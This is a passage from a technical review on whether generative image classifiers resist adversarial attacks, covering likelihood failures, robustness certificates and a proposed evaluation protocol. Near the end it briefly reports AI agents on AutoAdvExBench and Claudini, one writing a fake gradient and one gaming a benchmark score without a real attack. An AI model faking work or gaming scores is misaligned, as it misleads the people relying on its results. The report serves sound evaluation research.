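*Score-Based Generative Classifiers* (Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues, 2021) presents SBGC, a diffusion model that takes the class as an input and computes log p(x|y) by integrating a deterministic version of the noising process. SBGC picks the class with the highest likelihood, so its 0% robust accuracy is direct evidence against the idea that classifying by likelihood makes a classifier robust.

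*Your ViT is Secretly a Hybrid Discriminative-Generative Diffusion Model* (Yang, Shih and colleagues, 2022) trains a single transformer, HybViT, to label images and to remove noise from them. At test time, HybViT predicts p(y|x) directly and computes no likelihood. Its 0% accuracy under attack shows only that a discriminative classifier does not become robust by also learning to denoise.

*Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2019) introduced JEM, which treats the exponentials of an ordinary network's raw class scores as an unnormalised p(x, y). The network is trained both to label images and to give real images a higher probability than images sampled from the model. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) counts such models as generative classifiers because they model inputs and labels jointly, but the label still comes from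 the usual softmax over the scores. JEM kept 8.20% accuracy under L∞ attack and 26.37% under L2 attack at 0.5, so modelling the inputs may have helped a little, though far less than the theory suggests. When Grathwohl and colleagues trained the network on p(x|y) instead, its accuracy on unaltered images dropped from 92.9% to 30.1%, because each class then had its own unknown normalising constant.

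### Likelihood and irrelevant detail

Fetaya and colleagues had already given a reason to expect such failures. They studied flows, which are networks that turn an image into a code of the same size through reversible steps, so the image's exact likelihood can be computed. Knowing which of ten classes an image belongs to can add at most 2.3 to its log-likelihood, or 3.3 bits. On CIFAR-10 their flow needed about 3.5 bits for each of 3,072 colour values, or more than 10,000 bits per image. Training can therefore raise the likelihood much more by predicting fur or grass slightly better than by learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

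The flow trained on likelihood alone labelled 96.9% of MNIST digits correctly but only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images. Adding a classification loss raised these figures to 99.0% and 83.2% but slightly worsened the likelihoods. Even then, an image's likelihood under a wrong label was not unusually low. With ten classes, a class gets a probability of 99.999% if its log-likelihood is about 14 higher than the others', but log-likelihoods differ between ordinary images by much more than that. This casts doubt on whether a generative model can check that an image's content matches its label.

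Fetaya and colleagues then attacked the classifier when it was paired with a detector that rejects improbable images. The table shows the share of images on which each attack fooled the classifier, and the share on which it also escaped detection. The L2 bound was 1.5 on MNIST and 33/255, or 0.13, on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | MNIST: fooled | MNIST: undetected | CIFAR-10: fooled | CIFAR-10: undetected |
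|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at the classifier | 100% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Boundary Attack, aimed at the classifier | 82% | 43% | 100% | 67% |
| Carlini–Wagner, aimed at both | 100% | 17% | 99% | 6% |
| Boundary Attack, aimed at both | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack on both parts escaped detection 6% of the time. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the model's decisions, escaped every time, even though the detector's threshold was strict enough to reject 21% of ordinary images. An evaluator who had run only the gradient-based attack would have reported a strong defence.

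Fetaya and colleagues describe their MNIST models as robust, which overstates their results. The Boundary Attack fooled the classifier and escaped the detector on 43% of digits, although it was not aimed at evading detection. Without the detector, the classifier had no robustness at this bound. ABS, which has no detector, kept 80% accuracy at the same bound.

To find out why the two datasets differed, they blended pairs of images from different classes and measured the likelihood as one image turned into the other. A blend of two digits was much less probable than either digit, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs stayed above the detector's threshold throughout. On CIFAR-10 all 1,179 pairs did, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than real photographs. The Boundary Attack moves between images of two classes, so on CIFAR-10 it never had to cross a region that the detector would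 reject.

They then replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with greyscale CIFAR-10 images. Classification accuracy stayed at 98%, but the images were much harder to model, and blends of them behaved like blends of photographs. The background has nothing to do with the class, so this is good evidence that irrelevant detail causes the likelihood problem, although blending two images is not the same as attacking one.

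### A nearly perfect model can still fail

The experiments don't settle whether a sufficiently accurate model of the data would be robust. Fetaya and colleagues constructed a case in which even an accurate model is not robust. The numbers here come from one instance of their construction, with 200 dimensions and two equally common classes.

Class 0 has 99.9% of its points in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, and the other 0.1% spread through the ball inside it. Class 1 has 0.001% of its points in the same ball and the rest far away. Inside the ball, class 0 is therefore 100 times as likely as class 1. The model matches class 1 exactly but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and shell together.

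This error barely changes the overall distribution. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies near its surface, so the model still puts nearly all of class 0 in the shell, where it belongs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the standard measure of the difference between two distributions, is below 0.006 in both directions. But the inner ball holds only 1/1.1²⁰⁰, or about five billionths, of the total volume, so the model gives class 0 very little probability there. In that region, class 1 is about 1,900 times as likely as class 0 under the model.

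An attacker can take any point in the shell and move it inwards by at most 0.1. The correct label is still class 0, but the model classifies the point as class 1 with high confidence. The attack works for almost half of all data points. A likelihood detector doesn't help, because the attack makes the input more probable under the model.

Averages such as the divergence give almost no weight to a region where real data rarely fall, even when an attacker can reach it from nearly any input. A good average fit alone therefore can't guarantee robustness in general. The construction doesn't prove that models of real photographs have such regions, and Fetaya and colleagues leave open how much of the vulnerability comes from the model and how much from the geometry of the data.

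### Do better models escape the problem?

The flows of 2019 may have been poor models of photographs, and the problem might disappear with better ones. SBGC, the classifier of Zimmermann and colleagues, provides a fairly direct test. On CIFAR-10, it needed 3.11 bits per colour value, compared with 3.53 for the best classifying flow of Fetaya and colleagues, and it labelled 95.04% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 84.0%. It also passed the blending test, generally giving blends a lower probability than the originals across 500 pairs of images.

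PGD still fooled the classifier on all 216 images, under both an L∞ limit of 8/255 and an L2 limit of 0.5. Zimmermann and colleagues checked their gradients against numerical estimates. A single forward and backward pass took about 90 minutes. Together, a better likelihood, high accuracy and sensible behaviour between classes did not make the classifier robust.

"Score-Based Generative Classifiers" suggests two reasons why ABS did better on MNIST. Pixel distance suits digits better than photographs, and ABS uses a small code, while SBGC's code is as large as the image. Both reasons concern particular features of ABS rather than generative modelling in general.

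SBGC and the plain diffusion classifier both use diffusion models. SBGC computes the likelihood more faithfully but is much less robust than the diffusion classifier, which kept 35.94% accuracy in L∞ and 76.95% in L2. The diffusion classifier averages prediction errors over random noise of many strengths, and its accuracy depends heavily on how it weights those strengths. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, tried several weightings on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy was 44.53% with the ELBO's weights and 94.92% with the weights used to train the model. The ELBO's weights rise steeply as the noise gets weaker, so they emphasise the fine detail that Fetaya and colleagues blame. The diffusion classifier's robustness probably comes more from averaging over noise than from an accurate estimate of p(x|y).

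### What a certificate adds

Other generative classifiers may be robust even though SBGC failed, and a new attack may still defeat the diffusion classifier. A certificate can settle whether a classifier is robust around an individual image. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) defines an input's robustness radius as the distance to the closest input that the classifier labels differently, so no attack can succeed within that radius.

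Chen and colleagues derive a lower bound on this radius from the smoothness of the diffusion classifier. The classifier averages a network's output over Gaussian noise, so its own output changes gradually even where the network's changes abruptly. For example, if a function jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, averaging it over noise with standard deviation σ gives a curve with a slope of at most 0.4/σ. The slope is limited because a small shift of the input moves only a few of the noisy copies across the jump.

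Suppose that no class probability can change by more than L for each unit of L2 distance. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the label is then safe within a radius of

R = (p₁ − p₂) / 2L

For the diffusion classifier, L does not grow with the number of pixels, which is a theoretical advantage. But the radius can't exceed 0.39 even when the classifier is completely certain, and in practice it averaged 0.0002. Because the radius is proportional to the lead p₁ − p₂, the provable lead must have averaged less than 0.001.

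When Chen and colleagues dropped the terms with weak noise, the average radius rose to 0.156. They warn that this makes robustness easier to prove but may reduce actual robustness, since the classifier then receives only very noisy images. Neither version can certify the 76.95% measured at an L2 distance of 0.5, because 0.5 exceeds the maximum radius.

### Certificates for noised classifiers

Randomised smoothing gives larger radii. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a vote. If at least a share p of noisy copies would get the winning label, no change to the image within an L2 radius of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 95%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.64 = 0.82. The share is estimated from a finite sample, so each certificate has a small,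 chosen probability of being wrong.

The vote is useful only if the classifier can classify noisy images well, and the diffusion classifier's formula is for clean images. Chen and colleagues therefore derived two "noised" variants. EPNDC uses an ELBO for the noisy image and compares the classes only at noise levels above the one already present. APNDC makes one extra pass through the network to estimate the clean image, then picks the class whose denoised predictions come closest to that estimate. It acts like an average over many runs of EPNDC but takes almost no additional computation.

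The table shows the share of CIFAR-10 images that each method labels correctly with a certificate of at least the given L2 radius. DensePure, the best earlier method, uses a diffusion model to denoise the copies and an ordinary network to classify them. The method in the second row uses a simpler denoising method but the same diffusion model as APNDC, so comparing it with APNDC isolates the effect of replacing the ordinary network with a generative classifier.

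| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, original smoothing method | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 23.0% |
| Denoising, then an ordinary network | 76.6% | 59.8% | 41.0% | – |
| DensePure | 76.6% | 64.6% | 50.4% | 37.4% |
| APNDC | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

APNDC's lead over the second row grows from about 6 points at a radius of 0.25 to more than 13 at 0.75. This is the best evidence that a generative classifier can add robustness because, apart from the small statistical error, no future attack can overturn it. The lead over DensePure is smaller and almost disappears at a radius of 1.0. APNDC used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth as many as the earlier methods, which puts it at a disadvantage at large radii. Even with fewer copies, each CIFAR-10 image took about a billion passes through the network.

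On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, APNDC's certified accuracy was 46.3% at a radius of 0.25 and 32.8% at 1.0, well above the other methods tested. Its accuracy on unaltered images was only 54.4% at the smaller radius, so fewer images could be certified.

### How far the certificates reach in L∞

The certificates use L2 distance, whereas RDC's headline claim concerns L∞. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and an attacker who changes each of them by 8/255 moves the image an L2 distance of

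(8/255) × √3072 = 0.0314 × 55.4 = 1.74

An L2 certificate therefore covers every permitted L∞ change only if its radius is at least 1.74. APNDC's certified accuracy is 38.2% at a radius of 1.0 and cannot be higher at 1.74. A radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of up to 2.3/255, and a radius of 1.0 covers up to 4.6/255. The plain diffusion classifier's average radius of 0.0002 covers less than a hundredth of a brightness step.

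The conversion is strict, since many permitted L∞ changes have an L2 length below 1.74. But PGD typically pushes most colour values to their limits, so its perturbations are nearly that long. The 70.7% accuracy certified at an L2 distance of 0.5 makes the results measured for diffusion classifiers at that distance more believable but doesn't prove them. It gives almost no support to RDC's 75.67% accuracy at an L∞ distance of 8/255.

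These certificates also apply to classifiers other than RDC. The large radii are for a vote over noised variants, and the small ones are for the plain diffusion classifier. None of the certified classifiers includes likelihood maximisation, which accounts for more than half of RDC's measured accuracy under L∞ attacks, and the smoothness argument does not limit how abruptly that step's output can change.

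Chen and colleagues note that RDC could be combined with randomised smoothing, which works with any classifier. The certificate would then apply to RDC's vote over noisy copies of an image, not to RDC as they tested it. Certifying one image would take about four hours with 10,000 noisy copies, at 1.43 seconds for each run of RDC's fast version. RDC would also have to label heavily noised images correctly, the task that led them to design APNDC.

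## An evaluation protocol that would test the claim

A standard benchmark score can't settle whether ABS or RDC is robust. Croce and colleagues list three kinds of model that the RobustBench leaderboard excludes: models whose gradient with respect to the input is zero, randomised models, and models that optimise during inference. Binary ABS falls into all three categories because it rounds pixels, draws random codes and runs a search for every input. RDC falls into the last two. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on such models, as Chen and colleagues did, but it is a test for static networks and may overestimate the robustness of a classifier that optimises during inference. Croce and colleagues worry that the exclusions hold back useful research, and they recommend tailored evaluations for the excluded models.

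### Lessons from earlier attacks

By 2020 almost every new defence came with an adaptive attack by its own designers, according to Tramèr and colleagues, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They still defeated all thirteen defences they examined, using only known techniques. Many designers had reused an attack that broke some earlier defence without changing it to suit their own. Tramèr and colleagues advise starting with the simplest possible attack, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack failed. They also name six recurring themes:

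- Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing, and leave out loss terms that aren't needed.
- Find the components that decide the outcome and target those.
- Choose an objective that is easy to optimise, such as imitating the features of another class.
- Make sure that a higher loss really means a stronger attack.
- Try several ways of optimising the loss, including gradient-free ones.
- If the defence includes adversarial training, train it against a strong adaptive attack.

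Their attack on the deep Bayes classifier targeted one component and also changed the objective. The fourth theme is easy to overlook, but an attack with a badly chosen loss fails even with a perfect optimiser. In the earlier example, an attacker who maximises the average loss over random draws would choose r = 0.2, which fooled the classifier under none of the draws.

Croce and colleagues add advice for defences that optimise at test time. An evaluator should transfer attacks from the static network inside the defence, and use gradient-free attacks to check that the full defence is more robust than that network. The evaluator should then run white-box attacks on the full defence, trying several approximations of the backward pass if the true gradient fails. If the defence is random, the evaluator should average over draws or fix the random seed. An attack designed for the defence should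 beat the generic ones, and if it doesn't, something is wrong with the attack. The most effective attack differed among their nine cases, so none of these steps is enough on its own.

The five warning signs of obfuscated gradients are informative when they appear, but finding none of them is weak evidence that a defence is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) re-examined a defence that adds learned amounts of random noise inside a network. Its designers had found none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues trained it on 100 ImageNet classes against changes of up to 4/255. Under ordinary PGD, the network kept 50.94% accuracy without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust.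 All five versions of the noise they tried did worse than the network without noise at both perturbation limits tested.

Several other papers treated the five signs as a test that a defence can pass, although Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding attacks with EOT but caution that even these may miss some cases.

### Threat model and randomness

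An evaluation of a generative classifier should start with a written threat model that gives the perturbation norm and bound, what the attacker knows, and how many times the attacker may submit the same image. Without a stated submission limit, a randomised classifier can have two defensible scores, as DiffPure did when images were submitted once and when they were submitted ten times.

The designers should also publish the weights and working code, because a defence that nobody can run will stay unbroken even if it isn't robust. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers with public code to build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark of defences, but got the code from only 46 to work. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing documentation.

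Next, the evaluator classifies every unaltered image many times. The deep Bayes classifier mislabelled ordinary digits in 5–10% of runs, and without this baseline an evaluator may mistake such errors for successful attacks. Suppose the classifier gets an image wrong 5% of the time, and a useless attack produces 100 candidates and tests each once. The chance that at least one candidate "succeeds" is 99.4%, but if that candidate is tested again, the classifier will label it correctly 95% of the time. The evaluator should therefore choose candidates on one set of random draws and measure their success on another.

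Fixing the random seed makes the classifier deterministic. If white-box attacks still fail, randomness isn't the reason, and the evaluator should suspect a problem with the gradient. The evaluator then lets the seed vary and repeats the attack, averaging over random draws. The difference in accuracy under attack between the two tests indicates how much of the classifier's robustness comes from randomness. For a contrastive purifier, Croce and colleagues measured 56.4% with a fixed seed and 58.4% with 16 draws per step, so randomness contributed much less than it did for DiffPure.

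Using too few draws slows the attack and makes the classifier look more robust than it is. Suppose the true slope at a pixel is 1 and estimates from single draws scatter around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw gives the right sign 58% of the time, averaging 25 draws raises this to 84%, and averaging 100 raises it to 98%. The evaluator can't know these numbers in advance, so they should keep doubling the draws until the classifier's accuracy under attack stops falling.

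### Gradients through the inner search

The evaluator would next attack each part of the class score separately. GBZ's score had four terms, but only the label term differed between classes, so an attack on the total mostly optimized terms that could not change which class scored highest. For RDC, the evaluator would separately attack the parts of the score computed at weak, medium and strong noise. For ABS, the evaluator would attack the reconstruction error and the penalty on codes separately.

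The attack also needs a gradient through the inner search at the number of steps the classifier really uses. If the search converges, the attacker can get one without unrolling. The slope ∂E/∂z is zero at the best code z*, and it stays zero as the image changes and z* moves with it, so

∂²E/∂z² · dz*/dx + ∂²E/∂z∂x = 0

Solving for dz*/dx gives the implicit gradient. For example, if E = ½z² + ½(z − x)², the best code is x/2, and the equation correctly gives dz*/dx = ½. But if gradient descent stops after one step of size 0.25 from z = 0, the search returns x/4, and the implicit gradient is twice the true one. For ABS, the envelope theorem removes the dz*/dx term if the search converges. RDC takes only five noisy steps, which may not converge, so the attacker has to unroll them. Chen and colleagues computed exact gradients for only one step.

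An attacker can still benefit from computing perturbations on a shortened version of a defence's search. One defence in the study by Croce and colleagues runs 20 optimisation steps. Perturbations they computed on a five-step version left the full defence with 61.1% accuracy, compared with 65.9% for perturbations computed on the undefended network. An attack through all 20 steps might lower accuracy further.

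Any gradient, exact or approximate, needs a numerical check. For a gradient g, a random direction v and a small distance h, the evaluator compares

[L(x + hv) − L(x − hv)] / 2h with g · v

This takes two runs of the classifier per direction, however many pixels the image has. Both runs must use the same seed. With independent seeds, if the loss varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.5 and the change to detect is 0.002, the evaluator needs about 125,000 pairs of runs just to bring the noise down to the size of that change. If a classifier rounds its input, h must also be larger than the rounding step.

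This check catches errors that other diagnostics miss. In one test for *AutoAdvExBench*, an AI agent could not differentiate part of a defence, so it wrote a made-up gradient that returned the sum of the input pixels. Because this gradient is neither zero nor random, it could pass the measurements of gradient size and direction that Chen and colleagues offered as evidence for RDC, but it would fail a comparison with the real change in the loss. BPDA gradients will often fail the comparison too. An attack that uses such gradients may still succeed, but if it fails, the failure is weak evidence of robustness.

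The evaluator then varies the search. For every image that survives the attack on ABS, the evaluator can repeat the classification with ten times as many starting codes and steps. If the label changes, the image survived because the original search was inaccurate, as happened with Defense-GAN. For RDC, the evaluator would run one, two, five and ten steps under both BPDA and exact gradients. If the gap between the two widens with the number of steps, BPDA is getting worse, and any apparent gain in robustness under BPDA may come from the weaker attack.

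This test matters for RDC because its designers, Chen and colleagues, used BPDA to choose the limit on how far the optimisation may move the image. They compared robust accuracy under BPDA at several limits on 100 test images and picked 8/255. RDC may be most robust at that limit, or BPDA may approximate the gradients least accurately there.

### Checks that do not rely on the classifier's gradients

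Transfer attacks and label-only attacks can expose a gradient problem that every white-box test has missed. ABS and RDC contain no static network to transfer from, so the evaluator needs a substitute. For RDC, the obvious choice is the plain diffusion classifier, since attackers can differentiate it directly. Using several source models is better than using one. Croce and colleagues note that, for one defence, adversarial images computed on its own inner network transferred less well than those computed on an unrelated adversarially trained network, which suggests that the inner network was masking its gradients too.

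Label-only attacks need a control, the same attack run on a network of known robustness. The anti-adversary paper reports 86.0% accuracy under one such attack, both with and without its defence. The network scored 88.0% on unaltered images, so the attack had hardly worked on either version. RayS later did far better against both.

Raising the perturbation bound step by step helps catch attacks that have stopped working, whatever the cause. At about 128/255 in L∞, an attack can turn every photograph into the same plain grey image, so accuracy on ten equally common classes should be no higher than about 10%. With a slightly larger bound, accuracy should reach 0%. If it levels off well above 0%, the attack is failing and the accuracy measured at 8/255 is unreliable too.

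An image should count as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Chen and colleagues report the results of each attack on RDC separately. RDC labels 460 of the 512 unaltered images correctly. The BPDA attack fooled it on about 73 of these, and the Lagrange attack on about 63. If BPDA also succeeded on every image where Lagrange did, accuracy under the combined attacks is about 75.6%. If the two sets don't overlap, it is about 63.3%. The overlap is probably large, but it can't be calculated from the separate totals. When the classifier is randomised, the evaluator must also retest the combined set with fresh random draws, because each added attack gives the classifier another chance to make a random error.

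The last step is to compare the result with a static model and with any certificate. A fair comparison uses the strongest known attack on each model, even if the attacks differ. When Li and colleagues evaluated the purifier ADBM, they ran AutoAttack on adversarially trained networks but PGD with EOT on purifiers, because AutoAttack is weaker against random preprocessing. If the accuracy certified for the same classifier, norm and bound is far below the measured accuracy, the true robust accuracy remains uncertain even if every attack gives the same result.

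### How ABS and RDC measure up

The table rates the evaluations by Schott and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, and mentions later attacks where they fill a gap.

| Step | ABS | RDC |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model and release | Partly done: bounds stated, but the public reimplementation may differ from the original | Partly done: bounds stated and code public, but no rule on repeated submissions |
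| Variance on unaltered images | Partly done: new seeds for the lower bound, not for the labels | Partly done: variance of gradients, not of labels |
| Fixed seed, then enough EOT draws | Not done | Partly done: up to 10 draws on 64 images, no fixed seed |
| Each score term alone | Partly done: Latent Descent follows only the rival's reconstruction | Partly done: both stages tested separately, but not single noise strengths |
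| Exact or implicit gradients at full length | Partly done: Chen et al. traced gradients through the search in 2020 | Partly done: one step of five |
| Numerical check of gradients | Not done: the attacks used numerical estimates only | Partly done: BPDA compared with exact gradients for one step |
| Varying the inner search | Partly done: new seeds for the lower bound | Partly done: one and five steps under BPDA |
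| Transfer and label-only attacks | Done | Not done |
| Raising the bound to 0% accuracy | Partly done: attacks that look for the smallest successful change | Not done |
| Worst case per image | Done | Partly done: within each test, not across them |
| Static model and certificate | Partly done: static models tested, but the lower bound assumes a perfect search | Partly done: static models tested, but certificates exist only for related classifiers |

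Schott and colleagues ran a wide range of gradient-free attacks but had no exact gradients, while Chen and colleagues examined gradients closely but left out gradient-free attacks. Filling the gaps in RDC's evaluation takes much more computation, but some of the missing tests require little. For example, testing whether attacks transfer from the plain diffusion classifier only requires running RDC on images that an attacker can already compute.

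### Results that would support or refute each claim

ABS keeps 80% accuracy on MNIST at an L2 distance of 1.5, compared with 53% for nearest-neighbour classification. The claim would be strongly supported if accuracy stayed near 80% under an attack that uses the combined gradient with many restarts, and if a longer search left the labels unchanged. If accuracy fell to about 53%, the generative model would be no more robust than nearest-neighbour classification. If it fell to near 8%, the accuracy of the undefended network, the 2018 attacks would have missed most of the adversarial examples within that distance.

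The evaluator would compare Binary ABS in L∞ to the ordinary network with rounding, which Binary ABS beats by 13 points at a bound of 0.3. If stronger attacks closed that gap, rounding would account for all of the robustness. The evaluator would also have to ask people to relabel the attacked images, since at this bound many no longer show the original digit.

The claims that RDC beats adversarial training and that likelihood maximisation improves robustness could fail separately. The first would fail if RDC's accuracy fell below 70.90%, and the second if it fell to the plain diffusion classifier's 35.94%. An accuracy between these values would mean that RDC is partly robust, but less so than an adversarially trained network that runs much faster. RDC's lead would be credible if it survived PGD with EOT and exact gradients through all five steps, as well as transfer and label-only attacks,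 and if its accuracy reached 0% at large perturbation bounds. This support would still be provisional, because only a certificate can rule out a better attack.

### Sampling error and paired comparisons

RDC's 75.67% is the result for 512 images, and another 512 would give a slightly different figure. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.7567 × 0.2433 / 512) = 0.037

or 3.7 percentage points, which gives a range from 72.0% to 79.4%. The margin covers only the choice of images. A weak attack adds an error that always makes the classifier look better, and testing more images doesn't reduce it.

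The adversarially trained baseline, at 70.90%, has a margin of 3.9 points. If each model had faced its own random set of images, the margin on the difference between them would be 5.4 points, more than RDC's lead of 4.77. But Chen and colleagues tested both on the same images, which allows a more precise comparison. Images that both models get right, or both get wrong, say nothing about which is better. Only the images that split them matter. If RDC alone is right on b images and the baseline alone on c, the margin on the difference is

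1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is 512. RDC's lead is about 24 images. With b = 42 and c = 18, the lead is 4.7 points and the margin 2.9, so the lead is unlikely to be chance. With b = 112 and c = 88, the lead is the same but the margin is 5.4. The lead exceeds the margin if about 150 images or fewer split the two models. About 200 would do so if their errors were unrelated, but some images are hard for every classifier, so the real number is probably lower. Publishing the result for each image would answer the question at no extra cost.

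Small tests can also miss large effects. RDC's accuracy on 64 images was the same with one, five and ten draws per gradient. Even if no label changed, the true share of images on which more draws would fool RDC could be as high as 4.6%, almost all of RDC's lead. An evaluator would need about 7,000 images to reduce the margin of error on a single score to one percentage point.

### Attack cost is not robustness

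An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step, the setting that broke DiffPure, needs 4,000 gradients per image. One run of RDC's fast version takes 1.43 seconds, so the forward passes alone would take 1.6 hours per image, or 34 days for 512 images, on one graphics card. Computing gradients through five optimisation steps would take several times longer. A laboratory with a hundred cards could finish in days or weeks. That is a lot of computation, but a claim of robustness within 8/255 means that no adversarial example exists within that limit, however long it takes to find one.

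Croce and colleagues accept that heavy computation could become an advantage if the attacker needs more of it than the defender. A designer could make that different claim, but it would be stated in hours or money instead of a norm, and it would weaken as computers get cheaper. The defender must also run the computation for every image, while the attacker runs it only for the few worth altering. A service that labels a million images a day would need about 17 cards to run RDC, but a fraction of one for an adversarially trained network.

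Old software can accidentally make a defence harder to attack in the same way. None of the AI agents in the early *AutoAdvExBench* tests broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library. This was mainly because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks, so their failure isn't evidence that the defences are robust.

### Who should attack

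Designers know their system best, but they are poorly placed to test it. They have a reason to stop when an attack fails, and the assumptions behind their design may also limit the attacks they think of. An outside team that gets credit for breaking the defence has a reason to keep trying. However, skilled outsiders are scarce, and each defence takes them considerable work. Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences they broke.

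Results from AI agents have since weakened that conclusion. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues, 2025) measures how well an agent can break a defence when given its code. It contains 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An attack succeeds if it cuts accuracy to less than half its normal value. In the paper's final version, the best group of agents broke 87% of the simplified defences and 37% of the published ones. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 broke 79% and 30% on its own. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the simplified defences but only 13% of the published ones.

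These agents read the code and adapt their attack to it, which a fixed program such as AutoAttack can't do. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed recipe is enough, but adapting an attack no longer always requires a person. The 37% may understate the agents' success, because some of the published defences may keep more than half their accuracy under any attack.

The best agent in early 2025, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 31 of the 51 published defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. Its one-step attack worked on 13 and its full iterative attack on 11. Carlini and colleagues found that the agent never worked out how to fix obfuscated gradients. An agent like that would probably have failed on the generative classifiers ABS or RDC, and its failure would have been almost no evidence that they are robust.

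The 2025 results are a poor guide to current AI agents, which have improved greatly since then. In *Claudini* (2026), agents wrote new white-box attacks on language models that beat the strongest tuned baseline. One agent found a way to score well on the benchmark without producing a better attack, and the researchers excluded that result. This kind of shortcut is easy to detect for image classifiers, because anyone can check that an altered image stays within the bound and gets the wrong label on fresh draws.

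Agents are also cheap to run. In the early tests, their attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, excluding the months of human work spent building the benchmark. Before publication, a designer could therefore have many agents attack a classifier independently, each with the weights and a working copy of the code, and publish the worst result for each image. Human specialists could then concentrate on the classifiers that the agents fail to break. A successful attack would count equally whether it came from an agent or a human, but a failure by agents should count as evidence of robustness only if the same agents can break known cases of obfuscated gradients, such as Defense-GAN or the deep Bayes classifier, without having seen the published attacks.
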